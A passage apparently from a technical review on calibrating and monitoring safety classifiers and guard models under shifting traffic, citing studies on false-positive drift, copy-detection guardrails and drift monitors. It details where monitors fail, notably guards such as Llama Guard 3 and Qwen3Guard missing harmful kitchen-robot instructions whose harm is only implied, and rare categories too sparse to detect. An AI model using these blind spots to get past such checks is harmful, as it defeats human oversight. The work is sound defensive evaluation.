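*Available Guardrails* (2026) tests a base-rate correction on a system that answers only the requests it is confident about. When the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new share restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With an estimated share, it answered more requests at lower precision. For a category with a base rate of 0.017%, even a small error in the estimate could make the correction useless.

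A threshold based on benign scores doesn't move when the base rate changes, unless the operator sets it on unlabelled traffic. Shire and Kim tested a reset that kept the flagged share of all traffic constant across a model update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the same time, harmful prompts took up most of the flagged share. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 20.5% and 32%. The effect would be smaller for a single very rare category, because a fivefold rise from 0.017% adds only about seven harmful prompts per 10,000. That would hardly affect a filter that flags 100 benign prompts per 10,000, but it would greatly affect one that flags only one or two.

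### New kinds of benign content

Developers often set thresholds on curated example prompts, which differ from what real users write. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated instruction set. On real users' benign prompts, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it monitored. With 200 prompts, chance could plausibly explain a true rate of up to about 8%, so most of the excess must come from the change in content. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts improved control of the false-positive rate.

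Smaller changes in traffic can also raise the false-positive rate. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of the intended 1%. Claude's rate stayed below 1% in the same test and when they swapped the two collections.

The largest failure came from a guardrail that looks for copied text. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that compares an email assistant's reply with the stored messages it has read and raises an alert if they are too similar. Two language models each wrote 192 legitimate replies, and Xiao set a threshold for each model at which none of its replies caused an alert. At those thresholds, the classifier flagged 15 of 192 new legitimate replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from the other. The new tasks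 were of the same four types, but the wording of the requests and the format of the stored messages had changed.

The 192 calibration replies came from 24 request templates, with eight replies each, so the effective sample was smaller than 192. If the 192 benign scores were independent, the order-statistic rule would give 95% confidence that a threshold above the highest score has a false-positive rate below 1.6%. If each template counts as a single observation, the limit is 11.7%. An unlucky choice of templates could explain the 7.8% rate but is unlikely to explain the 35.9% rate. Moderation operators face the same risk if their benign examples come from a few users or prompt templates.

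A new threshold would not separate permitted copying from harmful copying. At the classifier's default threshold of 0.5, most alerts were for replies to users who had asked the assistant to quote a message or reuse a template. It flagged every reply that fully complied. These replies score high because they are copies, and the score does not reflect whether the user asked for a copy. Recalibration can't separate the two kinds of copying either, because it lowers the scores of all similar replies.

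### New kinds of harmful content

Guard models for chatbots may not recognize harm in a different setting. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave three such models instructions for a kitchen robot. Each instruction asked for an ordinary task and included a harmful reason, which was implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly. One instruction was to turn on a stove where the family cat likes to sit. Human annotators recognized the harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied it.

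The researchers first used thresholds that flagged 1% of benign chat prompts. They then reset the thresholds on 71 benign robot instructions so that each guard flagged one of the 71. The table shows the share of 51 harmful instructions flagged before and after the reset.

| Guard | Implied harm | Stated harm | Blunt harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% → 27% | 33% → 84% | 92% → 98% |
| WildGuard | 0% → 33% | 0% → 53% | 98% → 100% |
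| Qwen3Guard | 0% → 4% | 2% → 14% | 94% → 100% |

The old thresholds were too high for robot instructions, and resetting them let the guards catch much of the stated harm. The guards already ranked instructions with stated harm almost perfectly above harmless ones, with an AUC of at least 0.98. For implied harm, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.95, and most instructions still got through. When the guards were allowed to flag seven of the 71 benign instructions, 13% to 62% of the robot runs with implied harm still ended with the task done and no alert. At that setting, Qwen3Guard also flagged 13 of 51 harmless instructions written for comparison.

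Resetting the thresholds was a clear improvement, but the operating point remained imprecise because, with only 71 benign instructions, each new threshold depended on one or two high scores. Allowing Qwen3Guard to flag two benign instructions instead of one reduced the share of runs with stated harm that went undetected from 85% to 19%. By the order-statistic rule, a threshold that flags one of 71 guarantees only that the false-positive rate is below about 6.5% with 95% confidence.

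Per-class recalibration that preserves the order of scores can help with stated harm, as a lower threshold did, but like that threshold, it can't help with implied harm that scores below harmless text. Recalibration would also need labelled examples of the new harm, whereas Karne and Balaji's reset used only benign instructions.

Sometimes the meaning of a text changes while the text stays the same, for instance when a harmless word becomes a slur. The scores then stay the same too, so reweighting cannot correct for the change and only fresh labels can help. *Available Guardrails* simulated such a change. At a severity of 5%, recalibration on fresh labels raised precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered none.

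### Monitoring for change

Labels arrive slowly, so operators may want to monitor the scores themselves. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample. The monitor raised an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeded a set limit. It detected 86.8% of the changes, and with windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

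These changes were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful, while the reference sample was benign. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. An alarm also shows only that the scores have changed. In Shire and Kim's tests, the same statistic detected 97% of the damaging updates but raised alarms for nearly half of the harmless ones.

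A monitor of this kind is almost useless for a very rare category. If a base rate of 0.017% triples, the gap between the two distributions grows by at most 0.00034. Detecting that reliably would take more than 30 million prompts in each sample. Counting flags works much better. The example filter would go from about 115 flags per 100,000 prompts to 146, which would rarely happen by chance. But a change in benign content could cause the same rise, so the operator has to label some of the flagged prompts to find the reason.

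Monitoring with labelled data can also be slow to detect a problem. When *Available Guardrails* changed the correct answer for 2.5% of cases, monitoring with 2,000 labelled checks detected the change in only 11.3% of trials. A fall in recall is even harder to detect, because the missed prompts score below the threshold, and operators rarely review those. Finding them requires regularly labelling low-scoring traffic, sampled by score group and weighted as described earlier.
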